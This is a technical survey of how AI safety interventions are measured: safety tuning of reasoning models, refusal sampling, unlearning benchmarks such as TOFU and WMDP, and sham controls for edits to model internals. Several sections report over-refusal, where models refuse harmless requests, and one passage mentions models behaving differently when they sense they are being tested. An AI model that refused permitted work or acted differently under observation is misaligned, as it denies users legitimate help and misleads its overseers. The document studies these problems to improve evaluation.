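Short reasoning can't be the whole story, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same dataset and largely avoided the loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights W frozen and trains a small correction:

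W′ = W + (α/r)·BA.

LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a correction to its weights. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, of rank r, and α sets its size. A low rank allows the weights to change in only a few directions. With r = 1, three reasoning models became about as safe as they did with full fine-tuning and kept most of their accuracy in math, science and programming. Full fine-tuning had changed the weights in dozens of directions per layer, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that most of those changes were unnecessary for safety. LoRA did not help in the same way when they safety-tuned an ordinary instruction-following model.

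Other work changes the training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to safety examples that differ from the model's own way of writing, and has the model rewrite them before training. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples, and training on them gave Qwen3 models a favorable balance of safety and reasoning.

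Sun and colleagues change the training step itself. Let gₛ be the gradient for safety and gᵣ the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, a safety update would make reasoning worse, so the method replaces gₛ with

gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩/‖gᵣ‖²)·gᵣ.

This removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning. The average ability score went from 65.5% to 64.8% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 73.8% in a 14-billion-parameter model. STAR-1 reduced the same averages to 61.5% and 68.7%. Individual scores can still fall when the average barely changes. For example, the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

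Some safety tuning reduces a model's ability with little or no gain in resistance to attacks. Shen and colleagues applied ordinary supervised safety tuning to Qwen2.5-3B. Its score on a set of math problems fell from 66.3% to 23.8%, while its rate of resisting attacks rose only from 84.7% to 87.9%. In Llama-3.2-3B, math accuracy fell by more than half and resistance to attacks also fell.

The alternative method rewards the model for low-entropy answers to prompts from a safety dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, resistance to attacks rose from 84.3% to 99.1% and math accuracy from 49.0% to 51.2%. But the method is designed to concentrate probability on fewer answers, and none of the eight benchmarks in the main comparison measures diversity. Scores on all eight could hold steady even if answers to harmless prompts became more alike.

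The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues from the wider evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The experiments on reasoning models support this view, since the size of the loss depended heavily on the data and the training method.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Refusal rates also depend on how the evaluator samples. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different labels across runs, such as a refusal on one and partial help on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label on a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Some of this variation comes from the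 judge, because a few labels changed even under greedy decoding.

The rate of full compliance was lowest, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. Larsen warns that this may reflect less coherent text rather than safer behavior. Evaluators who raise the temperature therefore need to check that the answers are still readable.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at a temperature of 2, excluding the least probable tokens to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the prompts were still refused in a single sample. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, which a test using only greedy decoding would have missed. Not all of those answers were harmful, since the prompts included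 harmless ones that the models had wrongly refused.

Over-refusal can go unnoticed for the same reason. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms, which reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of safety training. Greedy decoding would have returned an ordinary answer each time, while a user sampling at a temperature of 1 would have been refused about once in ten tries. This was a single prompt, but it shows why harmless prompts need repeated sampling as much as harmful ones do.

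Larsen recommends one sample per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling results across temperatures. These numbers are meant for finding a prompt's usual label, and catching rare harmful answers takes many more samples.

### A score that gives no credit for refusing everything

Let r be the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and a the percentage of harmless requests that it answers usefully. Sun and colleagues combine the two with the harmonic mean, H = 2ra/(r + a), which is zero if either one is zero. STAR-1 had a safety score of 94.3% and answered 65.0% of harmless prompts across three tests, so its H is 76.9. RealSafe-R1 was safer than STAR-1, but it refused so many harmless prompts that its H was 51, below the untuned model's 67.

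*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score instead, which counts each refusal as a prediction that the request is harmful. F1 equals 2T/(2T + F + M), where T is the number of harmful requests refused, F is the number of harmless requests refused, and M is the number of harmful requests not refused. The invented results below use 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

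| Model | r | a | F1 (%) | H | r + a − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 50 | 97 | 65 | 66 | 47 |
| After well-targeted tuning | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| After tuning that spreads | 100 | 60 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Produces only broken text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

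The model that refuses everything has a higher F1 than the original model. Its F1 would be 95% on a test with nine harmful requests for every harmless one. A model that always answers "unsafe" benefits from the same weakness on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge the safety of agents' actions.

The harmonic mean is zero for a model that refuses every request, but 50 for one that refuses half of them at random. The sum in the last column, r + a − 100, is zero for any model that refuses regardless of what the request says. The sum also distinguishes blanket refusal from broken text, as long as the grader doesn't count broken text as a refusal.

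Even this score can rise while a model gets worse on harmless requests. In the table, the tuning that spreads raises the score from 47 to 60, although the model answers 37 fewer harmless requests out of 100. A developer has to compare the value of a before and after tuning to find out whether only the answers to harmful requests changed.

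## Unlearning experiments and the limits of forget and retain tests

Developers use unlearning to remove knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training teaches a model to withhold answers it may still know. Researchers usually test unlearning with a forget set of questions about what the model should no longer know and a retain set about what it should still know. A low score on the forget set and a steady score on the retain set are not enough to show targeted removal, because models with such scores have also written broken text, failed on harmless questions or regained the missing facts after a little further training.

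### How unlearning works and how it can break a model

The ordinary training loss for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises this loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss has no upper limit, so there is no natural stopping point. The push also gets stronger as the model forgets. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the total push on the model's raw scores as 2(1 − q), which is 0.2 for a token with a probability of 90% and 1.98 for one with a probability of 1%.

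Most words in an answer that a model is trained to forget are ordinary language. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", an example from *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the model only needs to forget the name, but gradient ascent makes every word less likely. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, argue that suppressing common words and punctuation doesn't help a model forget and risks damaging its general command of language.

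In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) saw this damage early in training. They tried gradient ascent alone, with ordinary training on retained answers, and with a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on those answers. Models began to write gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when the method used retain data. One answer about a writer's future plans ended in "running running running".

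Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer fades. Let s be the current probability of the whole forgotten answer divided by its original probability. From the loss function given by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, it follows that NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

2s^β/(1 + s^β),

which starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer becomes improbable. With β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues used, the answer must become about 59,000 times less likely before the step shrinks by half. According to a survey by Lizzo and Heck (2026), *Unlearning in LLMs*, NPO significantly slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes. It doesn't always prevent it, and in MUSE's tests NPO still sharply reduced the model's general usefulness.

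Neither method specifies what the model should say instead. Maini and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer forget-set questions with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", while continuing to train on retained answers. Training a model to refuse can make it refuse questions it should still answer. Chen and colleagues removed the training on retained questions from their own refusal-based method, which they designed for models that take both images and text. The model then refused every retained question, and its accuracy on them was 2%, compared with 62% for the full method. Yet it had the best score on every measure of forgetting, including a perfect 5 for the quality of its refusals.

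Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations instead of training it toward or away from particular answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe an early version, which works as follows:

1. Run text about the hazardous subject and ordinary text from Wikipedia through a frozen copy of the model, and record the activations at one layer.
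2. Train the working copy so that its activations on the hazardous text move a long way in a chosen direction.
3. At the same time, penalize any change in its activations on the ordinary text.
4. Update only the weights of that layer and the two before it.

The early version of RMU computed the direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt about being an expert from those for a prompt about being a novice. The later version uses a random direction (Tang and Khanna, 2026, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*). In both versions, the later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process, so the model is likely to produce broken text about the target subject. When Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts to attack the original model, it gave the answers within 50 steps, but an unlearned model was still producing gibberish after seven hours.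 A developer may accept gibberish on hazardous questions, but the same disturbance can also affect harmless text that resembles the hazardous text.

### What a model that never saw the data would score

A forget score should be compared with the score of a model that never saw the data, because that model will not score zero. For the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. They also trained reference models on only the remaining authors, to show how a model behaves when it has never seen the forget set.

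Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU questions before it learned about the authors in them, and 0.98 afterwards. ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, and a model that knows nothing about an author can still repeat words from the question. An unlearned model that scores near zero has therefore lost more than the facts about the authors. It may be refusing to answer, or it may no longer write sentences. On any metric, a score well beyond the reference model's is a sign of over-forgetting.

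TOFU's main measure of forgetting, the truth ratio, is the average probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one, with each probability adjusted for length. Maini and colleagues calculated this ratio for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the reference model. They compared the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A p-value above 0.05 means the test cannot distinguish the models. No method reached that level on the smallest forget set, and on the larger ones, the models that came close to the reference were no longer usable.

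This test also penalizes excessive unlearning. Suppose the reference model's ratios are mostly around 0.8. An unlearned model with ratios around 3 gives false answers higher probability than true ones, and its p-value could be as low as that of a model that forgot nothing. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports cases in which a model reached the reference level and then moved away from it as unlearning continued.

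TOFU tests general ability with questions about invented authors outside the forget set, real authors and world facts. In one run, scores fell fastest on those invented authors, fell more slowly on real authors and hardly changed on world facts. Maini and colleagues combine nine scores with a harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls the result down.

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues use a signed score to separate too little forgetting from too much. They had models unlearn Harry Potter books or BBC news articles, then compared the forgotten passages with similar passages that the model had never seen. Let A be the probability that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. For a model retrained without the forgotten passages, A is usually about 0.5. The score is

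PrivLeak = (A for the unlearned model − A for the retrained model)/(A for the retrained model).

If A is 0.1 after unlearning, PrivLeak is −0.8, because the forgotten passages still look familiar. If A is 0.9, PrivLeak is +0.8, because the passages look so unfamiliar that they stand out. Only one of the eight methods avoided a severe leak of either kind. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that the results of the underlying familiarity test can vary a lot between samples of passages.

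Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compare full answers instead of a few chosen ones. They sample 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from the reference model, score each answer under both models, and add the KL divergences in the two directions. On TOFU, many methods left the model further from the reference model than it had been before unlearning.

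Cho and colleagues also show that the truth ratio can be badly misleading. After gradient ascent on the smallest forget set, the model still gave some of the original answers word for word, even though the base-10 logarithm of the p-value had risen from −20.7 to −5.0, an apparent improvement. TOFU uses reworded answers, and with the original wording the figure was −31.1. Their own metric avoids this dependence on wording, but it rises with any difference from the reference model, including a change of style or a polite refusal. A high value shows that unlearning missed its target, but not whether the cause was refusal, damage or leftover knowledge.

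### Two patterns in the WMDP results

Retraining most real models costs too much, so evaluators have no reference model and rely on forget and retain scores alone. A common forget test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, computer security and chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 3,700. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The usual retain set is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects.

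The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reprints them from the WMDP paper. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget data than for other data. The last two columns correct for guessing by giving the share of the above-chance score that the model lost, (before − after)/(before − 25).

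| Test | Original (%) | After SSD (%) | After RMU (%) | Lost with SSD | Lost with RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 | 50.2 | 31.2 | 35% | 84% |
| Hazardous computer security | 44.0 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 47% | 83% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8 | 33.8 | 45.8 | 58% | 0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 53% | 3% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 46.5 | 63.2 | 50% | 11% |
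| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 53% | 97% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 33% | 50% |

SSD lowered the model's hazardous-biology score by 13.5 points, or 35% of its above-chance score on that test. It also removed 53% of the above-chance score on general knowledge. SSD therefore degraded the model generally, and the hazardous-biology score is not evidence that the method affected hazardous knowledge in particular. Reported alone, the 13.5-point drop would look like partial success.

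RMU was far more selective, with losses of 84% on hazardous biology and 3% on MMLU as a whole. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, so the chemistry score serves as a control for specificity. RMU left that score unchanged, while SSD removed more than half of its margin above chance.

RMU's damage was concentrated near its target. In virology, it removed 97% of the above-chance score, leaving the model at about the level of guessing. The MMLU average barely reflects this loss. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 26.5-point drop in one would lower the average by less than half a point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

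Some loss in virology may be appropriate, because the subject overlaps with the hazardous material. Thaker and colleagues point out that if retained questions depend on the forgotten data, successful unlearning should lower the retain score too. Without a retrained model, nobody knows by how much. The right goal on the hazardous questions isn't necessarily 25% either, because a model with sound college biology could rule out some wrong options without any hazardous training. RMU's score of 31.2% may therefore already be lower than a retrained model's.

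### Questions that touch both sets

Forget and retain sets usually have little overlap, so a method can do well by learning to tell which set a question comes from. Thaker and colleagues tested this by replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget data. They left out questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option might have been correct. The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because an absurd option is easy to rule out.

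With RMU, overall accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance, and accuracy in college biology fell by almost 30. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks scored below chance in every subject tested. Most likely, the virus name triggers the disturbance RMU trained into the model, which then disrupts how the model handles the whole question. This resembles over-refusal triggered by the word "kill", except that the model answers wrongly instead of refusing, so counting refusals would not reveal it.

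They also joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. The model trained to say "I don't know" refused both. ECO uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and corrupts them before the model processes them. It let the pair through, and the model answered both questions correctly. More often, ECO and the "I don't know" training treated the whole pair as forbidden. Joining the questions affected gradient ascent much less, although its answers to retained questions were worse to begin with.

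A simple filter can do well on the standard TOFU test without changing the model. Thaker and colleagues searched each question and answer for the names of forgotten authors and returned an apology whenever they found one. The filter caught at least 99.7% of forget-set questions and left every retained answer intact. On WMDP, the ECO classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which the testing software adds to the heading of many MMLU questions. Without the heading, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing between two classes.

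Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used forget and retain sets and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, published in November 2026, still measures unlearning on WMDP by accuracy on the hazardous questions and average accuracy on MMLU.

### Checking whether the model can still write

Multiple-choice tests can also miss severe damage to a model's writing. The evaluator usually compares the model's scores for the letters A to D and takes the highest, so the model never has to write a sentence. In the WMDP experiments, a model trained with an unlearning method called LLMU still had 45.2% accuracy on MMLU, well above chance, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

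Singh and colleagues therefore added two checks on written answers to general requests. The repetition score measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, and a low value means the text repeats itself. For the win rate, an AI judge rates answers from the unlearned and original models, and a tie counts as half a win. An unlearned model that writes as well as the original should have a win rate of 0.50.

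One experiment tested unlearning in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars. Each question had 15 rewordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all of them.

| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
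| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 2.0 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |

Four of the methods have almost the same MMLU score, between 57.5% and 57.7%, but their win rates range from 0.10 to 0.48. An evaluator who saw only the MMLU scores would have considered the four equally harmless. RMU almost preserved the retain score, but its MMLU score fell by ten points and it lost many of the comparisons of written answers.

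JensUn, Singh and colleagues' method, trains the model to answer "No idea" on the forget set and to match the original model's predictions on the retain set. With the ordinary loss, the forget gradient for an unlikely refusal word starts near its maximum size of 2, while the retain gradient starts at zero because the model hasn't changed yet. These early steps can do lasting damage to the model. JensUn instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Its gradient starts at only 0.007 for a refusal word with a probability of 0.1%.

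A model trained toward one fixed refusal might refuse too much. Singh and colleagues tested for this directly by checking 4,000 answers to related questions that the model should still answer, and found a refusal or broken text in 4.2% of them. The test is useful, but the combined figure doesn't show how many of these answers were refusals and how many were broken text.

On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, JensUn's win rate was 0.52, slightly better than the original model's, but its accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. The win rate doesn't reveal lost knowledge near the target because its prompts are general requests. The repetition score, like other word-counting metrics, can be high for text that is varied but poor. A model trained with DPO scored 722, above the original's 708, although its win rate was only 0.20.

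*Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to rate how coherent and well formed each answer is, from 0 to 10. This keeps a method from getting a high forgetting score by producing random strings. But a polite refusal is also coherent, so a model that refuses everything could get a high rating. Zeng and colleagues therefore add questions that need no private knowledge, such as what a person in a photograph looks like. They found that refusals learned on private facts can spread to these questions.

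None of these checks measures output diversity, so a model with a win rate of 0.48 could still give nearly the same answer every time.

### Suppressed knowledge can return

Unlearning can also suppress knowledge, leaving it in the model in a form that the test questions don't bring out. Suppression can produce the same forget score as removal or damage. It matters most when developers or customers train a model further after release, because ordinary training may restore what the unlearning appeared to delete.

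Singh and colleagues trained their unlearned models further on data unrelated to the forgotten facts. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent plus retain training, forget accuracy rose from 2% to 51%, compared with 76% before unlearning. The new data did not contain the answers, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to give them. Unlearning had badly damaged this model's writing (its win rate was 0.22) without removing the knowledge, so an evaluator can't take broken output as proof of forgetting.

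Other methods held up better under further training. RMU's forget accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%, and JensUn's from 0% to 3%. When the further training used the retain set, which covers the same historical topics but not the forgotten facts, RMU reached 24% and JensUn 23%. With twice as many unlearning steps, JensUn stayed at 3%. Tang and Khanna found that a short period of further training undid more than half of SimNPO's effect in their tests.

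Changing the form of the question can also reveal suppressed knowledge. Singh and colleagues found that testing with a single wording understated forget accuracy by up to 43 percentage points. But the original model's accuracy also rose, by 31 points, when a correct answer to any rewording counted. Much of the increase after unlearning may therefore come from giving the model more chances to answer, so evaluators should report the increase for both models.

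Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions without the option to refuse. A model steered toward refusal without further training did well on open questions, but chose the correct answer on 46% of the multiple-choice questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. In another test, they removed the part of their method that suppresses the answer and kept the part that teaches refusal. The refusals still scored 4.1 out of 5, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 50%.

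A score far below chance also reveals knowledge. If a model always ranks the correct answer last, its accuracy is 0%, but anyone who notices can find the answer by choosing the lowest-ranked option. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the full ranking. The correct answer's average rank among four options was 1.47 before unlearning and 2.63 after their complete method, close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The best rule they could find for recovering the answer from its rank was right 30% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

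Failed attempts to recover knowledge are weaker evidence than successful ones. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models and could predict the correct answers only slightly better than chance. This is evidence that the models don't store the knowledge in a form that such classifiers can detect, but they might store it in another form.

Further training can also teach a model something new, particularly when the data are close to the forgotten subject. If a reference model without the knowledge exists, evaluators can give it the same training and test to measure how much such a model would learn. A clearly larger gain in the unlearned model would suggest that its knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

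## Interventions on model internals and their control conditions

Researchers can also edit a model's weights or activations directly. This allows a control that training experiments rarely have: a sham edit of the same size in a random part of the model. If the sham reduces the target behavior as much as the real edit does, general degradation is enough to explain the drop. In several published experiments, though, the sham and real edits differed greatly in size.

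### Specific deficits and unequal tests

The reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. A patient who can no longer understand speech but can still do arithmetic shows a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. The injury may have affected something that only understanding speech requires. Or it may have weakened both abilities, and the arithmetic test may have been too easy to reveal the loss.

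The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, who studied cognitive deficits in schizophrenia, warned in the 1970s that a general deficit looks specific when the target test is harder or more reliable than the control test. Suppose an intervention divides a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.7 on every question. Its score would fall from 50% to 27% on a target test, but only from 98% to 95% on an easier control test.

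An unreliable control test hides damage in a similar way. If true accuracy falls from 70% to 50% on both tests, but the control test's grader marks half the answers right or wrong at random, the control score falls only from 60% to 50%.

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they removed 1,600 randomly chosen features from Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 70% to 38%, but its MMLU score fell only from 69.2% to 68.1%. With GSM8K as the target test and MMLU as the control, this random removal would have looked like a precise removal of mathematical ability.

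One likely reason is that math problems take several steps, while MMLU requires only a choice among four letters. If a problem has eight steps and the model must get all of them right, a drop in accuracy per step from 95.6% to 88.7% lowers the final score from 70% to 38%.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence because one intervention lowers the score on test A but not on test B, while another lowers B but not A. A difference in difficulty between the tests cannot explain both results. The unlearning experiments provided part of this evidence. RMU left hazardous-chemistry scores unchanged, and the large effect of SSD on the same test showed that the test could detect damage.

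Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate parts for the two abilities. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 simulations in which Plaut and Shallice produced a double dissociation by damaging a network without separate modules. This is less of a problem for a safety evaluator, who needs to know whether an intervention was selective but not how the model is organized.

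### Removing one kind of information

Researchers often look for information inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict some property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information:

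1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction w of length one, this replaces the activations h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
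4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

The removal method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), was originally a tool for reducing bias.

Removing anything from a model may make it worse, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second restores the removed information by attaching the correct label to each word's activations and retraining the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing information is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. If it doesn't, the intervention also removed something else.

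The table shows results for BERT, an early language model that represents each word with 768 numbers. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test its input included the words it had to predict.

| Information removed | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
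| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Names | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The evidence is clearest for broad part of speech. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, random removal lowered it by fewer than five, and restoring the labels more than made up the loss. For grammatical relations, the random control is less informative than restoration, because removing any 738 of 768 directions leaves hardly anything of the original activations. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the intervention must have removed other information too.

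Restored accuracy can exceed the original 94% because the correct labels give the model extra help. Adding them to the intact model raised its accuracy to 97% or 98%, so full recovery should mean reaching that level.

### When the sham is the wrong size

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. Random removal lowered accuracy more than INLP did for two of them. For detailed part of speech, accuracy was 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after random removal. For grammatical relations, it was 8.7% and 4.7%. Only broad part of speech passed the control, with accuracy of 73.0% after INLP and 90.2% after random removal. These figures come from a single run, but other runs gave similar results.

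Taken at face value, the control comparison provides no evidence that BERT uses detailed part of speech or grammatical relations, but the control probably erased more than INLP did. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 779 directions, and the control removed the same number of random ones. Random directions are almost never redundant, so 779 of them cover all 768 dimensions, and removing them erases the whole representation. INLP's directions overlap heavily. In a parallel test with hidden words, it removed 738 directions but eliminated only 425 independent dimensions.

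Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, computed from the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE removes the same number and provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property. Mean projection needed only 45 directions for detailed part of speech. Removing them lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. After the researchers restored the labels, accuracy was about 96.8% for all three properties.

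Here the sham may have been too small. On average, k random directions in a space of d dimensions capture a share k/d of the squared length of any vector. For 45 directions out of 768, that is about 6%, so the random removal barely changed the activations. Comparing the real removal with it shows that the choice of directions mattered, but doesn't show that a random change as large as the real one would have been harmless. The recovery after restoration is better evidence that mean projection was selective.

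A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer in their dataset depends on only two features, but removing both from one model left its accuracy at about 80%. Using the same procedure to remove the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in that model, though by 16.5 in another. They suspect that the models store the information redundantly and that the method removed too few directions. As with unlearned models, a probe's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the information is gone.

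Rozanova and colleagues also show why one random draw is not enough. They kept only a few random directions of a model's activations and discarded the rest. With as few as three directions, accuracy could equal the full model's or fall far below it, depending on the draw. By contrast, removing a few random directions consistently had no effect.

Repeating the sham intervention with new random draws solves this problem. If the real intervention were no different from a random one, it would have only a 1/(N + 1) chance of producing a larger effect than all N random draws. Meeting the usual 5% standard therefore takes at least 19 draws.

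Random changes can also have effects of their own. Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, included steering the model away from internal signs that it was being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this sometimes made misaligned responses more common. According to gentic.news, a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 cast doubt on using random or unrelated steering vectors as a neutral baseline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests without steering, 8% with random vectors and 9% with the intended vector. Most of the increase would then come from disturbing the model at all, and comparing only the 2% and the 9% would hide this.

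Learned interventions also have an advantage over random ones because training selects them for a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied parts of a model's internal state from one input to another and measured how far the answer moved. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single learned direction at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so copying the rest of the state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction, about two-thirds as far as the learned direction did.

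Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to stop rewarding ever larger effects. A fair sham control for a learned intervention would be learned by the same procedure, but with a meaningless target. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control, using directions computed from shuffled labels.

### Lesions in language models

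A lesion sets some of a model's weights to zero. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used lesions to find which weights help a model's activations predict human brain activity (*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*). They had brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. In six language models, zeroing the 1% of weights that mattered most across the three languages reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%.

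Cui and colleagues compared models with targeted lesions to randomly lesioned ones to separate the effect of losing important weights from the effect of losing any weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the targeted lesion raised perplexity on ordinary text from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million, so the model could no longer predict language. They acknowledge that the random control does not fully rule out general damage as the explanation.

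The way they chose the weights makes this worry more serious. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by how strongly training pushed to change it, which favors large weights. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would therefore usually change the model less.

Two further controls are recommended. In dose–response lesioning, researchers zero different percentages of the weights and see whether the targeted ability declines before general ability does. In a matched-performance control, they enlarge a random lesion until it damages language modeling as much as the targeted lesion does, then compare how the two lesions affect the targeted ability. For example, if the model predicts brain activity equally poorly after either lesion, the loss of general ability explains the poor prediction.

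Their lesions of language-specific weights are better evidence of selectivity. In Mistral-8B, zeroing the weights that mattered most for English hurt predictions most for English listeners, and the Chinese and French lesions likewise hurt predictions most for Chinese and French listeners. Each lesion serves as a control for the other two, and the models kept most of their general function. The separation was incomplete because the English lesion also affected predictions for French listeners, and the French lesion affected predictions for English listeners.

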